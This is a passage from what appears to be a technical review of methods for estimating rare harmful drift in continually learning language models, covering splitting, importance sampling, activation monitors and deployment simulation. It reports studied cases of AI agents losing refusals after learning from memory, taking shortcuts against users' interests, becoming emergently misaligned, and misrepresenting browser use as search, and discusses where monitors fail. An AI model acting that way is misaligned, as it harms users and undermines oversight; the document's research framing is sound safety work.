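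Splitting has no importance weights, so the equal-shift failure can't happen, but splitting can still miss a route to the event. If the progress score in the two-sided problem rises with θ, the algorithm drops runs that are heading down, and a typical estimate is again about half the true probability. A score based on the distance of θ from zero would keep runs heading in either direction. Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues show in *A large deviations perspective on the efficiency of multilevel splitting* that the thresholds should follow the most likely path to the event, and that even well-chosen thresholds often fall short of the best possible efficiency.

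## Whether harmful drift shows warning signs before it happens

Splitting and the cross-entropy method both need a progress score that rises before harm appears. Nobody seems to have measured such a score for rare drift in a language model, but several groups have followed models under conditions that made drift common. In these studies, some models got worse gradually, some changed after a single experience, and some changed in ways that showed in their behaviour only later.

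### Gradual drift

The clearest case of gradual drift comes from models that train themselves. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen2.5 models, each with 7 billion weights, for 200 steps using Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model invents coding problems, solves them and learns from the results. Every ten steps, they gave each model 400 harmful requests. The share of safe responses trended downwards throughout training, although the self-generated data contained nothing openly harmful.

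A repeated safety test could serve as a coarse progress score. With 400 requests, each measurement has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, and many simulated runs would differ by less than that. Shao and colleagues show one smoothed curve for each model, so a few abrupt drops could look like a steady decline. The curves also don't show how much runs of the same model would vary.

Agents that learn through memory can change quickly. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code before it had any memory, and 54.4% after three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. Shao and colleagues measured this agent only at the start and the end, so the result doesn't show how its refusal rate changed in between.

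Zhao and colleagues tested agents built on seven models with three sets of harmful requests, before and after the agents stored lessons from harmless tasks. The models' weights were frozen. The unsafe rate rose after learning for every model on every set. GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful browser requests before learning and 50% after, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet went from 17% to 23%. Longer prompts weren't the cause, since in a second experiment GPT-4o's rate was 51% with the lessons and 38% when extra instructions of the same length replaced them.

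When the agents kept adding lessons as they worked, their unsafe rates on household tasks rose sharply at first, then levelled off, and never returned to their starting values. In a longer run on web tasks, the unsafe rate of Qwen3-32B rose from about 52% to just over 55% over more than 800 steps. With 657 test cases, a single measurement has a standard error of about 2 points, so the first and last measurements alone would be weak evidence of a rise, but the measurements in between also trended upwards.

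The lessons stored in an agent's memory might give an earlier warning than a safety test. GPT-4o agents that retrieved seven or nine lessons at a time were less safe than those that retrieved one or three, even though each lesson was harmless. Most of the lessons that turned a safe response into an unsafe one described how to carry out a task. When Zhao and colleagues added examples of refusing harmful tasks, the unsafe rate rose much less, though the agents also refused more harmless requests. A progress score could therefore count how many stored lessons encourage acting and how many encourage refusing, though nobody seems to have tried this.

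All seven models drifted in these experiments, so drift was not a rare event. To study a rare event, a safety team would have to define harm as an unsafe rate far above the level where the curves flattened out. The experiments don't show how a run would get from that level to the higher rate, or whether the same score would predict the increase.

### A single triggering experience

Shao and colleagues also saw a sudden change. They wrote 40 sets of past experiences in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. With these in memory, leading models took the shortcut against the interests of the user or the company in more than 60% of cases, averaged over three runs. Without the memories, none of the seven models tested did so.

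They then let a customer-service agent build its own memory over 100 simulated rounds, and tested it on ten requests every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings.

The test had only ten requests. An agent that misbehaved on 20% of requests would still pass all ten about 11% of the time, so the agent's safety could have begun to decline before round 60. The logs also aren't enough to prove that one rating caused the collapse. Someone could test this by reloading the agent as it was at round 50 and continuing the run many times, with and without the high rating.

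If the rating caused the drift, tests of the agent's behaviour before the rating might have given no warning. The risk could still differ between runs, because an agent that is more willing to grant doubtful refunds is more likely to be rewarded for granting one. A useful progress score would have to measure that willingness, so its designers would need to know in advance that refunds matter.

### Emergent misalignment

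The most closely studied drift in a model's weights is emergent misalignment, which can follow training on a narrow fault. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested how reliably it happens. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion weights, on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and compared them with the same models trained on secure code. They ran the training twice for each model, with different random seeds. Another AI model scored 720 sentence completions from each trained model for alignment, from 0 to 10.

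Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion weights, became significantly misaligned in both runs. Three other models did so in only one of the two runs. For Llama-3.1-70B, the score fell 2.06 points further with insecure code than with secure code in one run, and 0.99 points further in the other, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Two runs are enough to show that chance matters, but too few to estimate how much. If one of two runs drifts, the 95% confidence interval for the probability of drift is about 1% to 99%.

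Misalignment usually appeared after the models had learned most of the coding task. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during about 40 training steps and looked for the last copy with no significant loss of alignment. For DeepSeek-V3.1, this was step 8 in both runs. For Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 in one run and step 12 in the other. On average, the models had learned 93% of the task by then. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping at that point would have avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the task performance. A loss too small to be significant could have begun earlier.

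A continually learning model has no planned last step, so the equivalent of early stopping would be to return to an earlier checkpoint when test results get worse. Because the drift starts late, a simulation that covers only the first few updates could miss it entirely.

Progress on the coding task would be a poor warning sign, since its average correlation with misalignment was only 0.07. A progress score based on truthfulness would have given an early warning in just one of the seven runs where general alignment declined. Truthfulness declined in 13 runs, but only five of them also had a decline in alignment. Among those five, the last safe checkpoint for truthfulness came before the one for alignment in one run, at the same step in another, and later in the other three.

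The pattern was different when Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice. All of them became misaligned, on average after learning 39% of the task. Early stopping couldn't prevent this without losing more than 10% of task performance. Reckless advice to patients is close to what the alignment test measures, so the task and the misalignment were hard to separate.

The choice of safety test also matters, because *emergent misalignment* is a broad label. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight behaviours separately. One of them could get much worse during a run while the overall rate of misalignment stayed low, and a progress score based on the overall rate would then miss the change. The benchmark covers 104 combinations but does not repeat each one with several seeds, so it gives little information about variation between runs.

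Signals from the weights have also proved unreliable. Earlier work had linked the onset of misalignment to a sharp turn in the direction of the weight changes. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for this turn while training Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They saw it in the first phase but not in the later ones, and it didn't consistently match the changes in behaviour. The model also seemed harder to misalign the second time, but this difference disappeared once they made the safe answers about as short as the risky ones. The length of the training examples can therefore affect whether a model drifts, although this result comes from a single model.

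### Changes that behaviour doesn't show

Models that behave equally well can differ in how quickly further training makes them misaligned. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trained small models on misaligned answers, then on harmless ones, then on misaligned answers again. The last phase started from checkpoints whose misalignment rates were close to the original rate, but models that had trained longer on misaligned answers in the first phase became misaligned again faster. This pattern held on average over three random seeds and also appeared in experiments on safety training and on the sentiment of film reviews.

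The harmless training restored the models' behaviour within a few steps but left a trace of the earlier training. A progress score based only on behaviour would rank these models equally, even though their probabilities of later harm differ. Since a simulation can copy a model, it could stress-test a copy by training it on a few harmful examples, recording how quickly it changes, and then discarding it, without affecting the original run. Scoring models this way would take a lot of computation, because every measurement requires extra training.

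Huang and colleagues' theory suggests another reason why warning signs can be hard to see. They calculate how a small update changes the probability of an aligned answer. In a simplified form, if q is the probability of a misaligned answer, then

change in q ≈ q × (1 − q) × push,

where the push depends on the training data and the model's current state. When q is tiny, even a strong push hardly changes it. The push has a steady effect on the log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)).

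Suppose q starts at one in a million and each update adds 0.1 to its log-odds. After 92 updates, q is only 1%, so a 100-question test would have found almost nothing. Over the next 68 updates, q rises from 1% to 90%. The drift looks sudden in the test results, although the log-odds have risen at a constant rate.

In a case like this, the log-odds would be a much better progress score than the observed failure rate. Measuring them early requires estimating q while failures are still far too rare to count, and an activation method such as QLD could help with that.

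### Activation directions as progress scores

A model's internal activations might change before its answers do. One common tool is the persona vector, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as the difference between a model's average activations when it shows a trait and when it doesn't. How far the activations at the end of a prompt lie along this vector predicts how strongly the model will show the trait in its reply.

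Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested a related method on models during training. For each of seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness, power-seeking and flattery, they found a direction by comparing activations when the model was instructed to show the trait with activations when it was instructed to do the opposite. At every checkpoint, they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the average activations had moved along each direction. They then used a statistical model to predict the rate of misaligned answers from the seven measurements.

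They fitted the statistical model to 48 training runs and tested it on 36 others, which covered four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, three new datasets and three random seeds. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. The monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised a false alarm on 2.0% of the safe ones. In 20 of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm at or before the first dangerous checkpoint.

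This is the best evidence so far that a progress score for drift is possible, though an alarm at the crossing gives no advance warning. The distance a model has moved isn't enough on its own, because two Llama runs moved almost equally far along the main direction of drift, yet one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. Harmless training can also move a model a long way. Most of the tests changed only a small set of added weights, and when Nghiem and colleagues trained all the weights, the size of the movement levelled off within ten steps, so other training methods or longer runs may need a new calibration.

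Splitting for very rare events would also need the score to rank runs that have already set off the alarm. If harm has a probability of one in a million and 2% of runs set off the alarm, reaching the alarm accounts for a factor of 50 in that rarity. The remaining factor of 20,000 depends on how well the score ranks runs past the alarm, and a test on 36 runs can't show how well it does that.

Misalignment directions can also mislead. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) derives a direction from 50 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers, and warns that it may partly reflect the answers' content or style. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), a model trained on bad medical advice became less misaligned when its own misalignment direction was removed, but more misaligned when the direction removed came from training the same starting model on insecure code. A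 score calibrated on one kind of drift could therefore rank runs in the wrong order for another.

### Many small pushes or a few large ones

Mathematical work on training gives another way to predict what rare drift looks like. Developers usually train models by some form of stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights to reduce the error on random batches of data. Each batch differs from the data as a whole, so the adjustments are noisy. Large deviations theory describes how this noise can carry the weights to values they almost never reach. The most likely route to those values depends on how often the noise is extreme.

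Noise has light tails if extreme values are very rare, as with a bell curve. With such noise, a rare event most likely happens through many small pushes in the same direction, as in the toy learner. *Large Deviations and Metastability Analysis for Heavy-Tailed Dynamical Systems* (Wang and Rhee, 2024) calls this the conspiracy principle.

Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What Is the Long-Run Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent?*, show that under light-tailed noise the long-run probability of being near a given region is roughly proportional to

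e^(−E/η),

where η is the step size and E is an "energy" that depends on the error function and the noise. Halving the step size therefore roughly squares a small probability. The toy learner is itself an example of stochastic gradient descent, with a step size of 0.1 and an error of ½(θ − x)². Halving its step size to 0.05 reduces the probability of harm from 8.4 × 10⁻⁸ to about 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

The energy, like the probabilities of rare deviations, depends on the whole shape of the noise distribution as well as its variance. Bajovic, Jakovetic and Kar (2022) show this dependence for the probabilities in *Large deviations rates for stochastic gradient descent with strongly convex functions*. Their results cover bowl-shaped error functions with a single minimum and steps that shrink over time.

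With heavy tails, extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. Wang and Rhee prove that a rare event then usually comes from the smallest number of large jumps that can cause it, while everything else behaves almost as usual. They call this the catastrophe principle. Gradient clipping, which engineers often use to limit the size of each update, can raise the number of jumps required.

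In the version of the toy learner whose experiences are 0 except for a rare +100 or −100, a single jump in θ is enough for harm. If we limit each change in θ to 0.5, harm requires three jumps close together, and its probability falls from about 10⁻³ to about 3 × 10⁻¹². Watching θ would give no warning of the first jump, because θ would be exactly 0 until it happened.

A large jump can also build up from ordinary data. *Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Gess and Heydecker, 2026) analyses a small network that learns from one example at a time. If the step size is large enough, some examples increase the network's error instead of reducing it, and an unlucky series of them makes the error spike. The probability of a large spike falls only as a power of the network's width, so it can stay substantial even in a huge network. Leaving a sharply curved region of the error function without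 a spike is exponentially unlikely. In this case, the error would be an excellent progress score.

These theories assume a fixed source of data, whereas a continually learning model affects the data it encounters. They also describe movement away from a region of the weights, which may be unrelated to harm. Composer's unwanted habits, for instance, did not require unlikely noise. Still, the theories suggest that how a model learns affects how it drifts. If each update averages over thousands of conversations and has a size limit, rare drift probably requires many updates. In a memory system, one entry might change everything that follows, as the refund seems to have done.

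### Which method suits which kind of drift

| Kind of drift | Example | Possible progress score | Most suitable method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Safety declining over 200 steps of self-training | Safety test, log-odds of failure or activations | Splitting |
| Single experience | A high rating for an unreasonable refund | Readiness to do what triggers the change | Importance sampling of the trigger |
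| Hidden change | Misalignment that returns faster after retraining | Activations, memory contents or a stress test on a copy | Splitting or weighted ensembles based on the internal state |

When drift is gradual, splitting can copy runs at many points along the way, whereas a cross-entropy proposal would have to alter many experiences. When a single experience causes the drift, importance sampling only has to make that experience more common, but someone has to guess what the trigger might be. When the change is hidden, splitting with a purely behavioural score would be no better than plain Monte Carlo until the change affected behaviour, so the score has to use the model's internal state. If nobody knows which internal changes are dangerous, weighted ensembles are the fallback.

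### What common drift says about rare drift

Most of these experiments have only a few runs per condition. If three runs all stay safe, the 95% confidence upper bound on the probability of drift is still about 63%. Even thousands of runs might not show how drift with a probability of one in a million happens, because its usual cause could differ from that of more common drift.

Suppose the toy learner's experiences follow the normal distribution, except that each step has a one in a million chance of an experience of +100. Mild drift, meaning a final θ above 0.5, happens in about 1.5% of runs, and about 499 out of 500 of these runs drift through many small pushes. Harm still requires a final θ above 1.2. Small pushes cause harm in only 8.4 × 10⁻⁸ of runs, while a jump from a single +100 experience causes it in about 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, so jumps account for more than 99% of harmful runs.

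An experiment with 10,000 runs would produce about 150 cases of mild drift, and there is a 75% chance that none of them would involve a jump. Someone who studied these cases would reasonably conclude that the learner drifts gradually, and might then build a proposal distribution that shifts ordinary experiences slightly upward but leaves jumps as rare as before. With 600 runs, that distribution would usually give an estimate of about 8.4 × 10⁻⁸, which is 250 times too low.

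## Whether the stream of experiences has a known distribution

Every method so far takes the distribution of experiences as given, and none provides a way to test whether it matches the distribution in deployment. The deployment distribution is unknown, changes over time, and depends partly on the model's own behavior, and an attacker may choose part of it. Critics can therefore argue that even an exact calculation of p would apply only to the assumed distribution, not to a real deployment.

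### How much a small error matters

Suppose the toy learner's experiences have a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of the assumed 1. The standard deviation of the final θ also grows by 20%, so the harm threshold is 4.36 standard deviations above the mean instead of 5.23. The true p would then be 6.5 × 10⁻⁶, about 77 times the original estimate of 8.4 × 10⁻⁸.

Errors that leave the size of the experiences almost unchanged can do as much damage:

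| Change to the toy learner's experiences | Probability of harm | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 × 10⁻⁸ | |
| Standard deviation of 1.2 | 6.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 77 times |
| Correlation of 0.2 between each experience and the next | 6.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 77 times |
| Average of the next experience is 0.3θ instead of 0 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 61 times |
| All three changes | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 14,000 times |

With the correlation, each experience on its own still follows the standard normal distribution exactly. In the fourth row, the learner's state affects its data only slightly. θ is typically about 0.27 from zero, which shifts the mean of the next experience by 0.08 standard deviations.

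Several hundred recorded experiences would be enough to detect any of these three errors, if someone looked for it. Rare experiences are harder to check. As the previous section showed, a one in a million chance of a +100 at each step makes harm about 250 times more likely, yet a log of a million experiences has a 37% chance of containing no such jump. Real experiences are also harder to check because each one is a whole conversation, and nobody knows which of its features matter for drift. Fan and Glynn found a similar sensitivity in the bandit problem, where regret can grow much faster than the theory predicts if the rewards differ even slightly from those the algorithm was designed for.

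### What a stream adds to single prompts

To test a fixed model, we need to know how often each prompt occurs. For a learning model, we also need to know the order of the experiences, how they depend on each other, and how the model's behavior affects them.

The order of the experiences can by itself decide whether a run ends in harm. If we take 100 ordinary draws from the toy learner's distribution and sort them from lowest to highest, the final θ averages about 1.5, so most runs end in harm. An attacker who controlled only the order could usually cause an event that happens by chance once in 12 million runs. In the bandit problem, the attacker would put the best option's lowest rewards first.

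Attacks can cause harmful drift more often than accidents do. Suppose attackers target one user history in 100,000 and succeed a tenth of the time. They then cause harmful drift in one history in a million. If accidents cause it in one history in ten million, even an accurate estimate of accidental drift covers less than a tenth of the total risk. Past logs are a poor guide to future attacks, because attackers change their methods.

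Research on performative prediction studies models whose deployment changes the data they encounter. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes this effect with a distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution of data produced by deploying a model with weights θ. Simulating a learning model requires this map for every state that a run passes through. Developers have data only for the states they have deployed, and the runs that matter most pass through states that no deployed model has reached. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) extends the map to include changes over time that are unrelated to the model.

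*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) points out that an error in one version of a model changes the data that trains the next, as when language models help generate their own training data. But *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) notes that fresh or accumulated real data can stabilise this loop, which may help a model like Composer that trains on new user sessions in every cycle.

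A fixed model in a long conversation has a milder version of the same problem. *TRACE* (2026) bounds the probability of at least one unsafe reply by adding up the probabilities at each turn. Each turn's probability is an average over conversations that the model helped to write, so estimating it from conversations with a different model may give the wrong figure.

### Assuming a share of attackers

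One way to supply a distribution is to state an assumption about the users. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, assume that a share η of users attack the model and that everyone else contributes practically nothing to the risk. This gives

P(harmful reply) ≈ η × P(harmful reply, given an attack).

Wang and colleagues generated attacks on Llama-3.1-8B with PAIR, a method in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another complies. A third model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, judged the replies. The data covered 2,016 requests, about half of them harmful, with 20 turns of attack on each. The researchers then applied subset simulation, the form of splitting that keeps a fixed share of samples at each stage. Their progress score used the direction in which the judge's internal activations varied most. Since a high score doesn't always mean a harmful reply, they corrected the result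 with a constant measured on labelled examples.

For values of η from 0.1% to 10%, the estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average. The reference values were uncertain by about 28%, so the true error could be much larger than 2.6%. The correction also depended on the type of attack. For GCG, a method that optimises strings of text to break a model's safety training, the old constant made the estimate 42% too low at an η of 0.1%. Remeasuring the constant reduced the error to about 3%.

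The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, so the harmful replies were rare only because η was small. If η were known, about 900 ordinary attacks would be enough to measure a 10% success rate to within a tenth of its value, and multiplying that rate by η would give the rate of harmful replies. But η is hard to know, and a tenfold error in it makes the estimate wrong by a factor of ten. Wang and colleagues describe the formula as a rescaling because public collections of requests are too small to model how a real population of users behaves.

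The formula could fail for harmful drift even if η were known. Drift may rise much faster than the share of attackers, as in the earlier example where three harmful experiences had to coincide. The formula also leaves out harmless users, whose tasks can cause drift too.

### Building prompts from a second model

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, construct a distribution of prompts that anyone can reproduce. Their method, RARETRAP, works as follows:

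1. Draw 200 random numbers from a normal distribution.
2. Use a fixed formula to turn them into 40 points in the space where a second language model represents its tokens.
3. Replace each point with the nearest token and join the tokens into a prompt.
4. Send the prompt to the model under test and score its reply.

Subset simulation then searches the space of random numbers for prompts with higher scores. It needs only the replies, so it works on models that outsiders can't inspect. Eshra and colleagues measured two kinds of wasteful output: replies of at least 20,000 tokens and extreme repetition. They tested ten open models for both, but tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only for long replies.

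The results depended heavily on the second model. Nemotron Nano 9B wrote overlong replies to 54.5% of prompts built from its own tokens, but to only 0.93% of those built with Qwen3-0.6B. For Mistral-7B, the same change raised the rate from 1.9% to 9.0%. Simulation error probably doesn't explain such large differences, since the average estimates agreed with direct sampling in all four settings where the team compared them.

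Eshra and colleagues warn that their figures do not estimate how common these behaviours are in deployment. The prompts are probably very unlike ordinary requests. When the team tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers can use their own conversation records instead of inventing a distribution. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI does this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They then used the share of replies with a given fault to forecast how often that fault would occur after release. The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of fault.

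In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), predicted and actual rates agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale and a median error of a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, but they were better than that assumption for 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

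For common faults, these results weaken the critics' case. Williams and colleagues separated the error caused by using old conversations from that caused by differences between the test system and the real product. If the test system had copied the product perfectly, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. Even estimates from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data.

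Errors in the simulated distribution can affect the probabilities of rare events much more than those of common ones. In the toy learner, raising the standard deviation from 1 to 1.2 increases the probability that the final θ exceeds 0.3 from 9.6% to 13.8%, a factor of 1.4. The same change makes harm 77 times more likely. A simulated distribution can therefore pass every test on common outcomes and still give badly wrong probabilities for rare ones.

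OpenAI says the method also can't detect failures that occur in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, which is a form of importance sampling.

For a learning model, the larger problem is that the method simulates only one reply. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful benefit from simulating several turns, but their models didn't learn between turns. A learning model that replayed old logs would learn from users' reactions to a different model. The simulation therefore needs users who respond to the current model, as splitting does.

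Williams and colleagues at OpenAI have made progress on a related problem, simulating the tools that a coding agent uses. Working from about 120,000 internal coding sessions, they had a language model produce the tools' responses. Another model then tried to tell real continuations of a session from simulated ones. At first it mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. Once the simulator had the original session, the code at that point, and examples of past tool responses, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This suggests that a simulated environment can respond realistically to a model in ordinary use. But rare drift may depend on how people react to a model that has already begun to behave strangely, and there are few records of that.

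### Acting on drift as it happens

A critic might give up on forecasting and monitor the deployed model instead. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, tested this idea on image classifiers. Their system watches for changes in the incoming images and in the classifier's confidence. It also requests correct labels for a small random sample of recent images and calculates

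upper bound on the current error rate = error rate in the sample + a margin for chance.

The classifier keeps running as long as the bound is below a set limit. If the bound rises above the limit, the system sends cases to a fallback such as human review, then restores an earlier version of the classifier or retrains it. The margin accounts for repeated checking, so with 95% confidence the bound holds at every step.

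With a limit of 20%, the full system had 0, 1 and 0 safety violations on three changing streams of images. When alarms triggered no action, there were 46, 63 and 52 violations. Constantly updating the classifier resulted in 3, 6 and 4, but used more than twice the resources of the full system.

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, apply a similar approach to agents, scoring every search and tool call as well as the final answer and interrupting runs whose combined score is too high. In a simulation where searches and tools became less reliable partway through, 0.6% of runs after the change were failures that the system accepted, compared with 10.4% when it scored only final answers. The system interrupted 68% of all runs, up from 57%. Most of the improvement came from scoring whole runs, since a version that made no adjustment for drift already reached 1.3%. Opoku and Banahene say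 that no method can guarantee the same risk level after drift without an assumption linking the old data to the new. Fresh labels, which the image system uses, reduce the need for such an assumption, but someone has to supply them.

Monitoring works much better for common errors than for rare, severe ones. To show with 95% confidence that a model gives harmful replies less than once in a million, reviewers would have to check about three million replies and find no harm. A model that updates every few hours would have changed long before they finished. Monitoring also can't provide a probability before release, when developers have to decide whether to release the model or which of two update rules to use.

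Developers can combine the two approaches. A simulation that includes the monitor and the return to an earlier version would estimate the probability of drift that the monitor fails to stop.

### Several distributions, or the worst of a family

When the true distribution is unknown, an estimate under a stated distribution can still help in choosing between models. Eshra and colleagues point out that a fixed source of prompts gives every model the same test. They tested Qwen3.8-27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning with prompts from two sources. The ranking was the same with both, although Qwen was 55 times as likely as Nemotron to write overlong replies with one source and 13 times as likely with the other.

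The order can also change. Suppose we make the toy learner more cautious by halving its step size, so that the new θ is 0.95θ + 0.05x:

| Experience at each step | Harm with the original rule | Harm with the cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 8.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Normal, standard deviation 1.2 | 6.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Usually 0, but +100 or −100 once in 10,000 steps | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.4 × 10⁻³ |

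The cautious rule is far safer when the experiences are normally distributed, but slightly more dangerous when they include rare jumps. A jump moves the cautious learner half as far, but its effect fades more slowly, so θ stays above 1.2 for 28 steps instead of 21. A jump can therefore happen earlier and still leave the run in harm at the end. A comparison of update rules should include distributions that differ in ways that could matter, such as how strongly experiences depend on each other and how often extreme ones occur. If one rule is safer under all of them, that is good evidence for choosing it, even though none of the distributions is exactly right.

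For a decision about whether a risk is acceptable, developers could use the highest estimate from the list. Mathematicians have also found bounds that cover every distribution close enough to an assumed one. The choice of how to measure closeness matters a great deal. Allowing a Kullback–Leibler divergence of just 0.01 from the toy learner's assumed distribution lets p rise from 8.4 × 10⁻⁸ to 0.12%. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (2019) recommends Rényi divergences, which are better suited to rare events because they can give more importance to large differences in the tails. For any order α above 1, the Rényi divergence is

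R = ln(average of (true probability/assumed probability)^α)/(α − 1),

where the average is over runs from the assumed distribution. If p is the probability of harm under the assumed distribution, the true probability is at most

(e^R × p)^((α − 1)/α).

*Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence* (2013) develops bounds of this general kind, which require calculations only under the assumed model.

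Such bounds can be loose for long streams. If the toy learner's true standard deviation is 1.2, the tightest bound from this formula is 3.4%, about 5,000 times the true probability. The bound is loose because the divergence adds up over all 100 experiences, including early ones that barely affect the result. Comparing only the two distributions of the final θ tightens the bound to 2 × 10⁻⁵, but nobody can write down the distribution of a language model's final state.

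Worst-case guarantees for conversations have a similar problem. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) points out that the simplest guarantee multiplies together the lowest probabilities of staying safe at each turn. Even if each probability is 99.9%, the guarantee falls to 37% after 1,000 turns. The paper gets better guarantees by grouping similar conversation states, but it doesn't study models that learn from the conversations.

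A less ambitious use of the same mathematics is to find out which assumptions most affect the estimated probability. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2018) derives bounds on how quickly a rare-event probability changes with the model's parameters. The bounds apply whichever simulation method produced the estimate. Developers could use them to decide which features of real experience streams to measure most carefully.

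## How an estimate can be checked and what it costs

Nobody can confirm an estimate of 10⁻⁸ for a large model by counting how many runs drift harmfully, because a relative error of 10% would take 10 billion runs. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) gives a price of $330 for fine-tuning a model with 397 billion weights on 50 million tokens with Tinker, a commercial training service. At that price, 10 billion runs would cost $3.3 trillion. Even a relative error of 100% would take 100 million runs and cost $33 billion.

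Ordinary runs can still show that an estimate is too low. If an estimate of 10⁻⁸ were correct, 300,000 runs would have a 0.3% chance of producing any harm, so a single harmful run would be strong evidence against it. If the true probability were 10⁻⁵, the same number of runs would have a 95% chance of producing at least one case of harm. That test would cost about $100 million for the large model and $1.4 million for a model with 8 billion weights, which Huynh says costs $4.55 to train on a rented processor.

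### Tests with a known answer

The probability for the toy learner can be calculated exactly, so any method that can't recover 8.4 × 10⁻⁸ is wrong somewhere. For some more realistic learners, only part of the answer is known. When the error function is quadratic, the results of Bajovic and colleagues give the exact rate at which the probability of a large deviation shrinks as training goes on, but not the probability itself. A simulation should reproduce that rate.

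Engineers could also plant a rare failure in a large model's simulated experiences. Suppose the simulator swaps in an unsafe model whenever three particular phrases have appeared in the same run, and each phrase independently has a one in 200 chance of appearing. The planted failure then has a probability of 1.25 × 10⁻⁷. A second team, which doesn't know about the phrases, estimates the total probability of harm. If its estimate is well below 1.25 × 10⁻⁷, its method has missed a route to harm. This is a severe test for splitting, because the model's behaviour doesn't change until all three phrases have appeared. A fairer version would let each phrase change the model slightly.

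Another option is to retrain a small model many times. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists the rental price of an H100, a common AI processor, at $2.80 an hour in March 2026, so $1 million buys about 357,000 hours. The smallest probability that this many hours can measure to within 10% is about 3 × 10⁻⁴ if each run takes an hour, 5 × 10⁻⁶ if it takes a minute, and 8 × 10⁻⁸ if it takes a second.

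Published drift experiments are far smaller than this. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains models on three tasks in all six possible orders, which is thorough for the field. Schreiber and Goldstein evaluated more than a million responses, but they trained each model on insecure code only twice. That many responses can measure the behaviour of a few trained models very well, but two training runs per model give almost no information about how often training goes wrong.

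Another check is to try the method on a less rare version of the event. Lowering the toy learner's threshold from 1.2 to 0.8 raises the probability of harm to 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, which about 410,000 ordinary runs can measure to within 10%. If importance sampling or splitting gives a different answer at 0.8, it can't be trusted at 1.2 either. A matching answer is weaker evidence about 1.2, because the usual cause of harm can change as the event gets rarer, as it did in the earlier example with rare jumps.

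Two methods can check each other if they have different weaknesses. Importance sampling with a proposal based on the content of experiences would probably not miss the same route as splitting with a score based on activations. But a cross-entropy proposal and a splitting algorithm that use the same progress score could easily both miss the same route. Reichherzer and colleagues made two estimates for one version of their coding model, and both were far too low for a similar reason, since they came from the same batch of outputs.

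### A judge that makes mistakes

We have assumed so far that the safety test is always right, but in practice the judge is usually another language model, and when drift is rare, even a small error rate can produce far more false flags than true ones. Suppose true drift occurs in one run in a million and the judge wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000. In a million runs, the judge flags about 1,000 harmless runs and one harmful one, so about 99.9% of the flagged runs are false. Counting every flagged run as drift makes the estimate about 1,000 times too high.

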